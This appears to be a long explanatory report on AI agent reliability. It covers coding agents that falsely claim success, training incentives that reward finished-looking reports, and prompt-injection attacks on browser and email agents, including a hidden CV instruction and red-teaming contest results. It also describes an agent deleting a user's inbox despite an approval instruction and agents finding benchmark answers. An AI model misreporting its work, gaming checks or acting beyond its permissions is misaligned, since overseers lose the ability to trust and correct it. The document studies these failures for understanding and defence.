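Incident reports can't show how common misreporting is, because they rarely cover work that went well. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined 20,574 logged sessions from 1,639 software projects. They used a language model to find places where a developer corrected an agent or objected to its work, then used a second pass to discard findings that the log didn't support. Of the 16,118 remaining episodes, 22.58% involved an inaccurate report, typically a premature claim of success. Only violating instructions (38.33%) and misreading the developer's intentions (26.95%) were more common.

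Misreporting made up a growing share of these episodes between February 2025 and April 2026, but this is weak evidence that agents are getting worse at reporting what they did. The total rate of episodes fell, so misreporting's share could have grown because other errors declined faster. Developers were also moving to command-line agents, where misreporting accounted for 26.66% of episodes, compared with 20.36% in code editors. When Tang and colleagues analysed the two groups separately, the share rose in both, but neither rise was statistically significant.

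About 90% of the episodes made extra work for developers or reduced their trust, but did not damage any system. Among the minority of episodes with a visible resolution, the agent fixed the problem unprompted in 3% and only after the developer objected in 91%.

This method misses every false report that a developer believed. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) looked for those by comparing the claims in 435 work reports from randomly chosen sessions with the log up to that point. In 162 of the reports (37.24%), at least one claim was false or went beyond what the log supported, and 57 contained three or more. The published accuracy figures for their detection method imply that about one claim in five was unfaithful.

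The standard is strict because it includes claims that lack enough support but may still be true, and it gives a wrong count of to-do items the same weight as a false statement that a fix is live. The sessions came from developers who had agreed to publish their logs, and probably involved mostly Claude models from early 2026.

Yang and colleagues also classified 339 claims that agents admitted were wrong after users challenged them. About 69% overstated what the work had achieved. Only 13 misdescribed an action the agent had taken or claimed to have taken, and 21 misstated the result of a check. Fabrication of the kind Lemkin described therefore seems much rarer than exaggeration, at least among errors that users caught.

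Agents that exaggerated had often done real work. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but had sent the result to the wrong copy of the project. Another reported that a repair was "deployed and healthy" when the health check had examined the previous version. In both cases the evidence was genuine but didn't support the claim, so a supervisor who asked only whether the checks had passed would have accepted the report.

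Sorting out a report the user had challenged took an average of 4.3 more messages from the user and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent time. The medians were three messages and 5.6 minutes. One such dispute is tolerable, but the total grows quickly for someone who supervises several agents.

### How far to trust "done"

An agent's owner needs to know what share of its "done" reports are false. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, provides most of the data needed to estimate this. He analysed 9,876 runs of a simulated customer-service test in which the final state of a database shows whether the agent did the job. He counted a run as a "false success" if the agent failed but its last message claimed a completed action, such as a refund. The last column below assumes that every successful run also ended with a claim of success.

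| Service | Runs | Failures | Failures reported as success | "Done" reports that were false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | about 11% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | about 12% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | about 0.4% |

In the telecom test, the simulated customer could check the state of the system independently, which may explain the low figure. But telecom was the only service where this was possible, and it also differed from the others in other respects. Rates also varied widely between models. GPT-5.2 reported success in 13% of its failures, and Qwen3-Max-Thinking did so in 79%. Qwen3-Max-Thinking is a reasoning model, but it tended to use its reasoning to justify a claim of success instead of checking the database.

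Agents' admissions of failure are much more trustworthy than their claims of success. *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build other agents, compared the builders' final reports with the record of their work. The record contradicted nine reports, all of which claimed completion, and none of the 21 that admitted partial completion or failure. An owner short of time can therefore accept an agent's report that it couldn't finish and concentrate on checking claims of success.

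An agent that fails less often makes fewer false reports of success, even if it is no more honest about its failures. If an agent finishes 80% of its jobs and reports 45% of its failures as successes, about 10% of its "done" reports are false. If it finishes 95% of its jobs and misreports failures at the same rate, that share falls to 2.3%.

Models can also become more honest about their work. For its June 2026 system card, which reports how a model was tested, Anthropic had models summarise a coding session in which tests failed and features were missing. According to Digital Applied (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a dishonest summary 65.2% of the time, compared with 4.6% for Fable 5 and 3.7% for Opus 4.8. A drop that large suggests that false reports by language models are avoidable, at least when the record clearly shows the failure.

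The same card also covers everyday work, where failures are less obvious. *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026) summarises the card's discussion of 886 sessions inside Anthropic with Claude Mythos 5, a restricted model released alongside Fable 5. The failures included skipping checks that would have taken almost no effort and presenting guesses as facts. A model can do well on the summary test and still present guesses as facts, because a guess may be wrong even when no failed test shows it.

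### Training that rewards looking finished

Agents may misreport their work partly because of how developers train them. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes the behaviour in high-scoring attempts more likely. Suppose a model has failed a task, and the grader gives an honest admission a score of h, between 0 and 1. A false claim of success scores 1 if the grader believes it and 0 otherwise. If the grader believes such claims with probability q, they score q on average, so training favours the false claim whenever q is greater than h. If admitting failure always scores 0, training favours false claims even when the grader believes only one in fifty.

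Language models used as graders accept false claims of success. Advani had five models judge whether agents had completed their tasks. Given one false success and one real one, the best judge would identify the false one 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The judges rated runs with confident closing messages as more complete, regardless of what the agent had done. In *AgentProcessBench*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) also found that models checking agents' individual steps were biased towards marking them correct.

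A related incentive exists for factual questions. Slashdot's *OpenAI Says Models Programmed To Make Stuff Up Instead of Admitting Ignorance* describes a September 2025 paper by OpenAI researchers and a university colleague, which concluded that most mainstream evaluations reward hallucination. They give no points for admitting ignorance, so a model can score higher by guessing.

Direct evidence that this incentive causes false work reports is scarcer. Yang and colleagues cite one close case, Qwen-AgentWorld, in which a model trained to imitate the output of tools learned to add assurances of success. Its scores from an AI judge rose, but its accuracy didn't. Halstead and Westover describe OpenAI's o3-mini claiming to have done work it wasn't able to do. They argue that OpenAI's method of training models to reason about written rules could cause this, but they also list other explanations.

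Tang and colleagues offer a milder hypothesis, that training rewards working code and a finished-sounding answer, while honest reporting gets less attention because it is harder to measure. Yang and colleagues propose to test this by training agents with feedback on individual claims. Until somebody does, the evidence is a clear incentive, graders that respond to it and one close example. That makes the explanation plausible, but there are simpler ones, such as that agents can't see what their commands changed.

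OpenAI has tried training a model to report its own misconduct. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI Has Trained Its LLM To Confess To Bad Behavior*, the model produces a separate "confession" about how it did a task, and most of the time, though not always, it admits to any bad behaviour. Researchers can check these confessions on tasks where they already know what the model did, which makes them more useful than an apology that an angry user has demanded.

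### Replacing the agent's word

In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak (2026) proposes that an agent's report should only mark a job as ready for checking, and that independent evidence should decide whether it is complete. In one set of trials she describes, a model submitted work every time, but an outside check found that it had solved the task in only 44% of the trials.

For much programming work, software can easily check what an agent did. In the *Truthgate* experiment, the host computer reran the original tests on the finished code and kept its own log of every file change. The agent had no way to edit that log, which matters because an agent with permission to write to its own log could also remove entries.

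But a log may show that a command finished without showing that it had the intended effect, and tests cover only what somebody thought to test. Closing these gaps by hand is slow, and even trained reviewers sometimes disagree. For *AgentProcessBench*, two trained experts labelled each of 8,509 steps in 1,000 runs as helpful, neutral or harmful, and they agreed on 89.1% of steps.

AI checkers are improving. Yang and colleagues built one on GPT-6 Astra that compares each claim in a report with the log. It found 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. When they just asked the same model whether the report contained unfaithful claims, it found 60%. The method did far better than Advani's judges, probably because the model was newer and had specific claims to check. However, an agent trained against such a checker might learn to write reports that get past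 it.

Advani tested a faster filter that looks for patterns of words and checks each run in about a thousandth of a second. When it flagged 10% of runs for human review, it caught 72% of false successes, compared with 13% for the best AI judge. Half of the flagged runs were false alarms. The filter also needs examples from each new field of work, and rewording honest failure messages to sound confident changed its verdict in roughly a fifth to a quarter of cases.

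Whether a report is worth checking depends on how much harm a missed failure would do. For the agent whose "done" reports are false 2.3% of the time, if each check takes five minutes and always finds the failure, checking every report saves time only if a missed failure would create more than about 3.6 hours of work. A typo on a web page usually creates less work than that, while a lost customer database creates far more.

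Software can't check every report an agent makes. If an agent claims that all the records it deleted were dummies, the software may have nothing to check the claim against. Research conclusions, such as those in the overstated write-ups from Epoch AI's test, need an expert to judge them. An agent's explanation of why a system failed is also hard to verify, because a repair can work even if the explanation is wrong.

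A check after a deletion may come too late. YoloFS, a filesystem, holds back an agent's file changes until the user accepts them. On 112 routine tasks, agents using it succeeded 99% of the time, as often as without it, and interrupted the user less. A filesystem can't hold back an email or a payment, so those still need an approval step.

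## Autumn 2025 to early 2026: agents in browsers and inboxes

Much of the work that browser and personal-assistant agents do involves emails, bookings and payments. In October 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT Atlas, a web browser with a built-in agent, to compete with products such as Comet from the AI search company Perplexity. Critics treated these agents as a separate danger for two reasons. They work inside accounts the user is already logged in to, so they can do almost anything there that the user can. They also read web pages and messages from strangers, some of whom write instructions for the agents.

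Anthropic, which has its own browser agent, gives much the same explanation. Any page, advertisement or embedded document can carry malicious instructions, and an agent that clicks, downloads files and fills in forms gives an attacker many actions to exploit.

### One line in a CV

In December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. It gives the example of a recruiter who asks a language model to score CVs against a job's requirements. One applicant has added hidden text telling the model to approve their CV for interview. If the model approves it because of that text, the applicant has carried out a prompt injection.

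SQL injection exploits a similar flaw in older software. An attacker types a database command into a form field, and a carelessly written program runs it. Programmers can prevent this completely by sending the command and the user's text to the database separately, so that it never treats the text as a command. They can't do the same with a language model, because the request and the CV reach it in the same prompt. Developers can mark which part is data and train the model to favour the user's request, which makes an attack less likely to work but doesn't rule it out.

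David C therefore thinks prompt injection may never be fully mitigated. He advises developers to assume that an attacker can use any tool the agent has, and to limit those tools with ordinary software rather than the model. The article also recommends that a model processing someone's text have only that person's privileges while it does so. In the shop with the test records, an agent reading order comments would have no more access than an anonymous customer.

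The rule is sound, but following it would make an assistant less useful. The assistant would lose access to the calendar, files and outbox whenever it read a stranger's email, and people want an assistant largely because it can use all of these together.

### Private data, strangers' text and a way out

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, had already described the combination of permissions that makes data theft possible: access to private data, exposure to text an attacker might control, and a way to send information out. An agent with access to an ordinary email account has all three. If an agent can't send information out, an attacker can still fool it but can't collect what it finds.

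Willison listed 17 cases in which researchers had found this kind of weakness in products from companies including Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. The companies fixed nearly all of them promptly, usually by blocking the way data could leave. But a user who connects tools from several suppliers can recreate the weakness, and no single supplier can then fix it. Most of these cases were demonstrations rather than crimes. *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, a page on Willison's blog, quotes his September 2025 remark to The Economist that nobody had yet had millions of dollars stolen this way, though he expected it to happen eventually.

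His rule is about theft, but a tricked agent can also do harm without sending out any private data. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to check for urgent email. An instruction in a marketing message leads the agent to mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. The summary looks normal, so the user misses the deadline.

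Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, objected to how much access agents need. At the South by Southwest festival in March 2025, she described an agent that finds a concert, books the tickets and tells the user's friends. It would need access to the browser, a payment card, the calendar and the messaging app, which is close to administrator control of the whole device. Signal encrypts messages so that only the people in a conversation can read them. An agent on one person's phone would read them after decryption and would probably send them to a company's servers for processing.

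This harm can happen without an attacker or a mistake, and it affects friends who never agreed to use the agent. Running the model on the phone would keep the messages off the servers, but the agent would have just as much access.

### Gartner's advice to block AI browsers

In December 2025 three Gartner analysts wrote that companies' security chiefs "must block all AI browsers in the foreseeable future", as quoted in TechNewsWorld's *Gartner Recommends Avoiding AI Browsers — for Now*.

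Infosecurity Magazine's *Gartner Calls For Pause on AI Browser Use* lists prompt injection and stolen credentials among the risks, along with several that don't require an attacker. For example, an agent might book the wrong flights, or employees might tell the browser to complete their cybersecurity training for them. Gartner expected agents' mistakes to remain a concern and thought cautious organisations might need to keep blocking AI browsers for longer.

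Javvad Malik of the security training company KnowBe4 replied that blanket bans rarely last, and that companies should assess the AI service behind each browser. Security Boulevard's *Gartner’s AI Browser Ban* (2025) called the ban futile because the technology had already spread throughout companies. Widespread use may make a ban hard to enforce, but it doesn't make the browsers any safer.

Researchers at the University of Washington tested seven such browsers in early 2026. Since 1995, browsers have enforced a "same-origin policy", which stops one website from reading another's data. According to Darinor's *The Same-Origin Policy Is Only as Strong as Your Browser Agent* (2026), a prompt injection on one page could use the agent to get around this policy in four of the seven. An agent that can read every open tab can copy information from a bank's page to a stranger's. This result is a good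 reason for caution, though the difference between products also supports Malik's case for judging them individually.

### The 1.45% figure

In August 2025 Marcus cited a contest in which attacks on even the most secure agent succeeded 1.45% of the time. He argued that a single success can be devastating, and that an important public system is already in trouble if it fails once in 100,000 attacks.

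The contest ran for a month in spring 2025. Gray Swan, an AI security company, organised it with the UK AI Security Institute, and almost 2,000 people made 1.8 million attempts to get 22 models to break their rules in simulated jobs. Gray Swan (2025) reports that attacks succeeded least often against Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning switched on, which failed in 1,613 of 110,089 conversations. That is 1.47%, slightly above Marcus's figure. The highest rate was 6.49%, for Llama 3.3 70B.

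These rates come from attacks by people competing for $171,800 in prizes, so they don't mean that one ordinary task in 70 goes wrong. Many participants also attacked directly, by posing as the agent's user. The owner of an inbox has more reason to worry about indirect attacks, which hide instructions in something the agent reads. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), the paper on the contest, reports that indirect attacks succeeded 27.1% of the time and direct ones 5.7%. The paper must have counted attempts differently here, since its overall average of 12.7% is higher than any model's headline rate. Still, the size of the gap suggests that 1.45% understates the risk for agents that read strangers' text.

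Marcus is right that small failure rates matter more for attacks than for accidents, because an attacker can try again. With a 1.47% chance of success per attempt, an attacker would be more likely than not to succeed within 47 independent attempts.

Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.6, reported by VentureBeat in February 2026, show that repeated attacks on an agent are not independent. When the agent worked through a graphical interface without extra safeguards, the first attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would reach 98% after 20 attempts, but the actual figure was 78.6% after 200, or 57.1% with safeguards. Some targets are evidently much harder to attack than others. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed.

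Gray Swan ran another contest in late 2025, this time allowing only indirect attacks. Dziemian and colleagues report that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. An attack usually counted as successful only if the agent's final answer also hid what had happened.

| Contest | Lowest success rate | Highest success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Spring 2025, direct and indirect | Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning, 1.47% | Llama 3.3 70B, 6.49% |
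| Late 2025, indirect and concealed | Claude Opus 4.5, 0.5% | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 8.5% |

The two contests' rules differed too much for the table to measure progress. In the later contest, attackers could see the whole conversation and knew which action they had to cause. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call the rates an upper bound for attacks that get a single turn. On the other hand, most models ran with reasoning switched off, and an attack that caused harm without hiding it often didn't count as a success. Several of the paper's contributors work for companies whose models it ranks.

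*Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reports that participants successfully attacked every model at least once. The models differed sharply in how vulnerable they were, and more capable ones were not always safer. Across the 13 models, the correlation between models' scores on a science test and attackers' success was weak (−0.31) and not statistically significant.

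Marcus blames the models' vulnerability on their superficial understanding. This result is some evidence against that explanation if scores on hard science questions measure understanding at all, which Marcus would probably deny. How a company trains its models seems to matter more.

### OpenClaw and Summer Yue's inbox

OpenClaw brought these risks to people's own computers. Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, published it in November 2025 and renamed it OpenClaw at the end of January 2026. It is a free personal assistant that takes requests through messaging apps and works with whichever language model the user connects. Willison noted that after two months it had over 114,000 GitHub stars, a mark of approval.

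When Steinberger announced the new name, he wrote that prompt injection was still an unsolved problem for the whole industry and advised people to use strong models. The choice of model makes a large difference. In *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026), indirect attacks on OpenClaw succeeded 12.5% of the time with Claude Opus 4.6 and 65.0% with GPT-5.2. But stronger models can also be more vulnerable. In a related test, OSS-120B, which has weaker safety training, resisted better than the GPT models because it often missed the planted text.

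Employers were warier of OpenClaw than hobbyists were. Futurism's *Safety Last* reports that Meta and other companies banned it from work machines. Palazzolo's *Nvidia, Startups Race to Make OpenClaw Safer to Use* reports that Chinese government agencies and state-owned enterprises warned their staff about it.

In late February 2026 Summer Yue, who directed alignment and safety research at Meta's superintelligence lab, posted that she had told OpenClaw to "confirm before acting" and then watched it "speedrun deleting your inbox". She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to her Mac mini "like I was defusing a bomb". Fortune (2026) counted close to 10 million views of the post. Yue didn't say in the post how many emails were deleted. The often-repeated figure of hundreds appears in OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), which has an AI-generated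 summary.

In replies to the post, Yue explained that she had asked the agent to suggest what to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she agreed. This had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that the software had to condense the conversation and lost her instruction in the process. She called it a rookie mistake.

Nobody attacked Yue's agent, so better resistance to prompt injection would not have saved her email. Her approval step, like Lemkin's code freeze, existed only as a sentence in the prompt. A permission to read and label messages but not delete them would still have applied after the condensing. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* reports that the agent later apologised and promised that it wouldn't happen again, but that promise, like the approval step, is only text. Many commenters worried that less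 technical users would have had little chance of intervening, which seems right. An agent that takes orders from a phone should at least have a stop button there.

### Defences, and what the companies concede

Developers have made progress since then. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 5, a 2026 model, on 129 browser scenarios. No attack succeeded when two safeguards were running, one to scan incoming text for hidden instructions and one to block dangerous actions. Without them, the attack success rate was 3.7%. On a more general test from Gray Swan, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time, down from 5.5% with Opus 4.8.

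Zero successes in 129 scenarios is consistent with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%, and attackers will look for the cases the test missed. An outside firm hired by Anthropic also made 720 attempts against Claude Code's auto mode, and none succeeded. Willison wrote in August 2026 that he would love to believe the problem was solved but wanted more independent confirmation. He doubted that any automated check could catch a malicious program that the agent installs by following a project's ordinary-looking setup instructions.

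Gray Swan, which repeated its contest through August 2026, should provide more evidence. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a larger contest under way in November, with prizes for attacks on finished products instead of models alone.

OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder. It designed Lockdown Mode, which reached ordinary accounts in June 2026, on the assumption that some attacks will get through. The mode restricts the network requests that could carry data out, though OpenAI says planted text can still affect the accuracy of ChatGPT's answers. Willison approved of the design because the restrictions don't depend on a language model to enforce them, but he inferred that ChatGPT's default settings don't robustly protect users against someone determined to steal their data. OpenAI's security chief said the mode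 was meant for people at elevated risk because it makes the product less useful.

Fixed rules can also have flaws. In July 2026 a researcher found a flaw in the rule that limits which web addresses Claude's chat product may visit, and used it to extract a user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic fixed it by removing the feature responsible. A company can repair a rule like this once someone finds the flaw, but it can't stop attackers from rewording their instructions to a model.

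For coding agents, Willison recommends credentials that work only on non-production accounts with strict spending limits, so that a thief would gain little. An email assistant has to work in its user's real inbox, so the nearest equivalent is permission to read messages and write drafts, but not to send or delete anything.

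## February 2026: measuring reliability apart from accuracy

Whether an email assistant should send messages or only draft them depends on how predictably it fails as well as how often. Two agents can both score 90% on an ordinary benchmark but fail in different ways. One may fail at the same tenth of its jobs every time, so its owner can do those by hand. The other may fail at a different tenth each day, so its owner has to check everything.

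In February 2026, Rabanser, Kapoor and four colleagues at Princeton University proposed a way to measure an AI agent's reliability separately from its accuracy, the average share of tasks it gets right. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, they found that accuracy had risen steadily since 2024 while reliability had improved only a little. This is the most developed form of the sceptics' case. It doesn't depend on agents having low scores, since an agent could lead every benchmark and still be unfit to work alone.

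### Four dimensions

The researchers looked at how engineers define reliability in aviation, nuclear power and other industries where a failure can kill people. Aviation regulators, for example, aim for no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, no matter how well the average flight goes. The researchers took four dimensions of reliability from such standards and divided them into twelve metrics.

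| Dimension | Question | What the study measures |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the agent do the same thing when it repeats a task? | Spread of outcomes, actions and costs over repeated runs |
| Robustness | Does it still succeed when conditions change slightly? | Accuracy under changed conditions divided by normal accuracy, capped at 1 |
| Predictability | Does its stated confidence match its results? | Confidence after each task, compared with actual success |
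| Safety | How much harm do its failures do? | How often it breaks a rule, and how badly |

The robustness tests cover accidents and ordinary variation, not attackers, so a high score is no evidence that an agent resists prompt injection.

### Consistency in numbers

An agent's outcome consistency on a task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of its runs that succeed. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, one that succeeds nine times in ten scores 0.64, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. The study averages these scores over all tasks.

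Two agents can both have 90% accuracy on 100 tasks but differ in consistency. If one always succeeds at the same 90 tasks and always fails at the other ten, its consistency is 1. If the other has a 90% chance of succeeding at every task, its consistency is 0.64. A company that gives this second agent the same job eight times has only a 43% chance of getting eight correct results (0.9⁸). The argument about compounding errors uses the same multiplication, but for steps instead of whole jobs.

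Researchers call the chance of succeeding in all of k runs "pass^k". Benchmarks more often report pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k runs, which for this agent and eight runs is almost exactly 100%. That figure is useful to a programmer who can try eight times and keep the version that works, but not to an airline that has to treat eight customers alike.

Comparing pass^k with average accuracy can also suggest how an agent's failures are spread across tasks. *AI's Reliability Gap* (2026), a sceptical essay that builds on the Princeton study, gives both figures for two recent benchmarks. On banking support tasks, the best model succeeded about 37% of the time on average and in all four runs about 21% of the time. If it had the same chance on every task, it would succeed four times in a row only 2% of the time, so it must succeed at much the same tasks each time. On tax questions,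 the best model averaged 78% and got five in a row right 29% of the time, which is what equal chances on every question would give. If the 29% was measured rather than calculated from the average, the tax model's failures are less predictable, which makes it harder to supervise even though its average is about twice as high.

A drawback of the formula is that it rewards consistent failure. If an agent's chance of success on each task rises from 10% to 50%, its consistency score falls from 0.64 to 0. The researchers found that smaller models are often at least as consistent as larger ones, and suggest this is because larger models have more ways to attempt a task. Some of the difference may instead come from small models failing every time.

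### Confidence and harm

To measure predictability, the researchers asked each agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 after every task. A well-calibrated agent succeeds, for example, at about 80% of the tasks it rates at 80. Discrimination is the share of pairs of one success and one failure in which the agent was more confident about the success, and random confidence ratings would give about 0.5.

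An agent's confidence scores need to be calibrated and also to distinguish the jobs it gets right from the ones it gets wrong. If it reports 70% confidence on every job and gets 70% of them right, it is perfectly calibrated, but its owner can't tell which three jobs in ten to check.

The study defines risk as the share of tasks with a violation multiplied by the average severity of the worst violation in each, with severity set at 0.25, 0.5 or 1. If the agent in the shop with the test records wrongly deletes a real customer's account in one job out of 100 and breaks no other rule, its risk is 0.01 × 1 and its safety score is 0.99. Even with that high score, a shop that runs 50 such jobs a week would lose a customer's account about once every two weeks. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score so that a good average can't hide rare disasters, but the safety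 score can hide them too.

### The tests, and what the researchers corrected

The final version of the study covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. The researchers ran them on two benchmarks:

- GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, work with files and several steps of reasoning.
- τ-bench (tau-bench) simulates an airline's customer service, where the agent can issue refunds and change bookings. The researchers used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks, because the other 24 contained errors.

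Each agent did every task five times. The researchers then reworded the instructions, made tools fail and changed the format of the data. Where they could, they switched off the deliberate randomness in how a model picks its words. Products that leave it on may be less consistent than the scores suggest.

The February preprint covered 14 models and contained some mistakes. According to Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, a website that reports the current results, four outside readers found an error in the consistency metric. The old formula gave a negative number whenever an agent's five runs on a task did not all succeed or all fail, and the program turned negative numbers into zero. An agent that succeeded four times out of five therefore scored 0 on that task instead of 0.36.

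The mistake made agents look less consistent than they were. In February the researchers reported outcome consistency between 30% and 75%. Scores in the tracker's table now range from 55% to 87%, although the new models may account for some of the increase.

The researchers also found that agents could find the answers to GAIA. A file the agent could open contained the correct answer as well as the question. Folder names revealed which benchmark it was, and in many cases the agent went straight to a website with a copy of the answers. The researchers fixed all three leaks, along with a fault that had made the agent fail every task with an Excel spreadsheet. The leaks would have raised accuracy and the spreadsheet fault would have lowered it, so the February results for GAIA could be too high or too low.

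### What the corrected results show

The corrections did not change the main finding. Every new model was noticeably more accurate than earlier ones, but reliability rose only moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors on GAIA.

Progress varied considerably between the dimensions. Most agents handled failed tools and changed formats well, but several did markedly worse on GAIA when given reworded questions. Agents also tended to choose the same kinds of action on each run but in a different order. The order can matter if a run stops halfway, because an agent that charges a customer's card before checking the stock could leave the customer charged for an unavailable item.

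Recent models estimate their overall success rate much better than older ones did. But on GAIA they are no better at telling their successes from their failures, and some of the newest are worse.

Newer models also broke fewer rules on τ-bench. The most common violation for all the models was a wrong charge or refund. Serious violations were rare, but 26 tasks repeated five times make only 130 runs, and a model with no serious violations in 130 independent runs could still have a true rate of about 2%.

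At its last update, Princeton University's tracker included no model released after May 2026. Princeton notes that it had not yet tested Claude Opus 4.8. The tracker also lacks Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and the Gemini 4 models, so the study is not direct evidence about the strongest agents of late 2026.

### Does reliability really lag?

The claim that reliability "lags" compares two scales on which scores spread differently. In the tracker's table, accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%, while reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. More accurate agents have still generally been more reliable, at least on these two benchmarks together. The six most reliable agents are also the six most accurate, and the correlation across all 15 agents is about 0.92.

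The range is narrow partly because robustness, which makes up a third of the overall score, was near its maximum even for the least accurate agent, which scored 0.92. The most reliable agent scored 0.94. The test of failing tools was probably too easy. It was set to cause a fault in 20% of tool calls, but in the published code the testing program automatically retries each failed call up to three times, so only about 2% of calls would return an error to the agent.

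Some of the improvement in reliability may be accuracy counted twice. The tracker measures predictability, another part of the score, with the Brier score, which is 1 minus the average squared gap between confidence and result. An agent that is always 100% confident gets a Brier score equal to its accuracy. If it becomes more accurate, its predictability rises, even though it is no better at recognising its mistakes.

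Comparing how far agents fall short of perfect scores is fairer, though still rough. The least accurate agent failed 83% of the time and the most reliable one 25%, so failures fell by a factor of 3.3. The shortfall in reliability fell from 0.31 to 0.13, a factor of 2.4. Reliability still improved less than accuracy by this measure, but the gap is smaller than a chart of the two scores would suggest.

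The safety results are less certain than the rest because a model, GPT-4o, judged which actions broke a rule and how serious each violation was. GPT-4o, released in 2024, is older than most of the models it judged. The researchers list this among the study's limitations.

Some of the same researchers later found a case where accuracy and consistency rose together. Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, tested coding agents on reproducing the results of scientific papers from their code and data. They ran five OpenAI models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, five more times each. The most accurate model was also the most consistent, both in its results and in how much computing it used.

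Predictability was as poor as before. The agents succeeded 93% of the time but reported an average confidence of 32.1%, and none could tell its successes from its failures better than by guessing. Their confidence fell as they encountered more error messages, but the number of messages was unrelated to whether they succeeded. So as accuracy nears 100%, agents may become more consistent, at least on well-defined tasks, without getting better at recognizing their own mistakes.

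### Objections, including the researchers' own

Rabanser and colleagues accept that a perfectly accurate agent would also be perfectly consistent, but they say current agents are far from perfect accuracy. In *New Paper*, an essay on the February results, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that reliability stops mattering as a separate concern somewhere between 99.9% and 99.999% accuracy for unsupervised, high-stakes work. They doubt that agents based on language models are on course to reach that level.

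They also give reasons why they might be wrong. Their choice of metrics is partly subjective, although they fixed the list before running any experiments. Reliability has improved more slowly than accuracy, but its progress isn't necessarily slow. If the trend they measured continued in a straight line, agents would be fully reliable in about three years. They don't expect this, because they think going from 99% to 99.9% will be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%. Neither they nor their critics have data on that yet.

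A review of the preprint on PREreview, a site for public reviews of research, praises the study but objects that the overall score is sensitive to how the researchers weight its parts. It adds that engineers improve reliability mainly through the software around the model, which controls how many times the agent retries, what happens after a failure and when a person has to approve an action. The Princeton study used one such setup for each benchmark.

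A company that buys a finished product is buying both a model and the software that runs it, but the Princeton scores describe only one combination of the two. This may be the most serious gap in the study. In tests by Nadgir and colleagues, GPT-5.4 completed 94.9% of tasks inside OpenAI's own coding software but only 51.3% inside CORE-Agent, the setup introduced with the original version of the benchmark. That difference is larger than most differences between generations of models.

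Other researchers have adopted the four dimensions and added to them. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) argues that agents that act on outside systems also need tests of recoverability and governability, roughly whether people can undo what an agent did and keep it under control. These may matter more than consistency when deciding what permissions to grant, since an owner can tolerate an erratic agent if every action can be undone. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of how agents fail, calls the framework "one candidate template" for tests before release. It warns against both trusting agents too readily and dismissing them.

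The researchers' essay calls the findings tentative, but they have been less careful when addressing policymakers. In Princeton University's *RFC AI Agent Security*, a response to a request for information, they write that agents "cannot tell when they are likely to fail". The final study found that models differed widely in this ability, and that some of the newest showed real ability on τ-bench.

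Rabanser and colleagues also claim that tests like theirs could have revealed, before release, the weaknesses behind the Replit deletion and Operator's egg order. This is plausible for Operator, because a test could measure how often it skipped the confirmation, but less convincing for Replit. Testing the agent might have shown it breaking an instruction, but only a test of the whole platform could have revealed the shared database.

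### Helping a person and replacing one

The researchers distinguish augmentation, where a person reviews the agent's work before it takes effect, from automation, where the agent's output is final. An agent that gets 90% of tasks right and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a good assistant but an unacceptable replacement for a person. They think this is why coding assistants became popular despite making many mistakes.

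Nadgir and colleagues found some support for the first half of this. In a small randomised experiment with 20 papers, people working with an agent reproduced the results about twice as fast as people working alone. Every assisted session finished, while a fifth of the unassisted ones reached the three-hour limit.

The distinction depends on how people use a product, which can change without anyone deciding it should. Once approval fatigue leads a developer to stop reading the requests, the agent's output is in effect final and needs the higher standard.

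Rabanser and colleagues recommend that companies require minimum scores for consistency and safety before moving an agent from a sandbox to a production system. This is sensible if the company runs the tests on its own tasks, with its own permissions. A shop can't use a published score for airline bookings to predict how an agent will treat its customer records.

### Checkable and open-ended tasks

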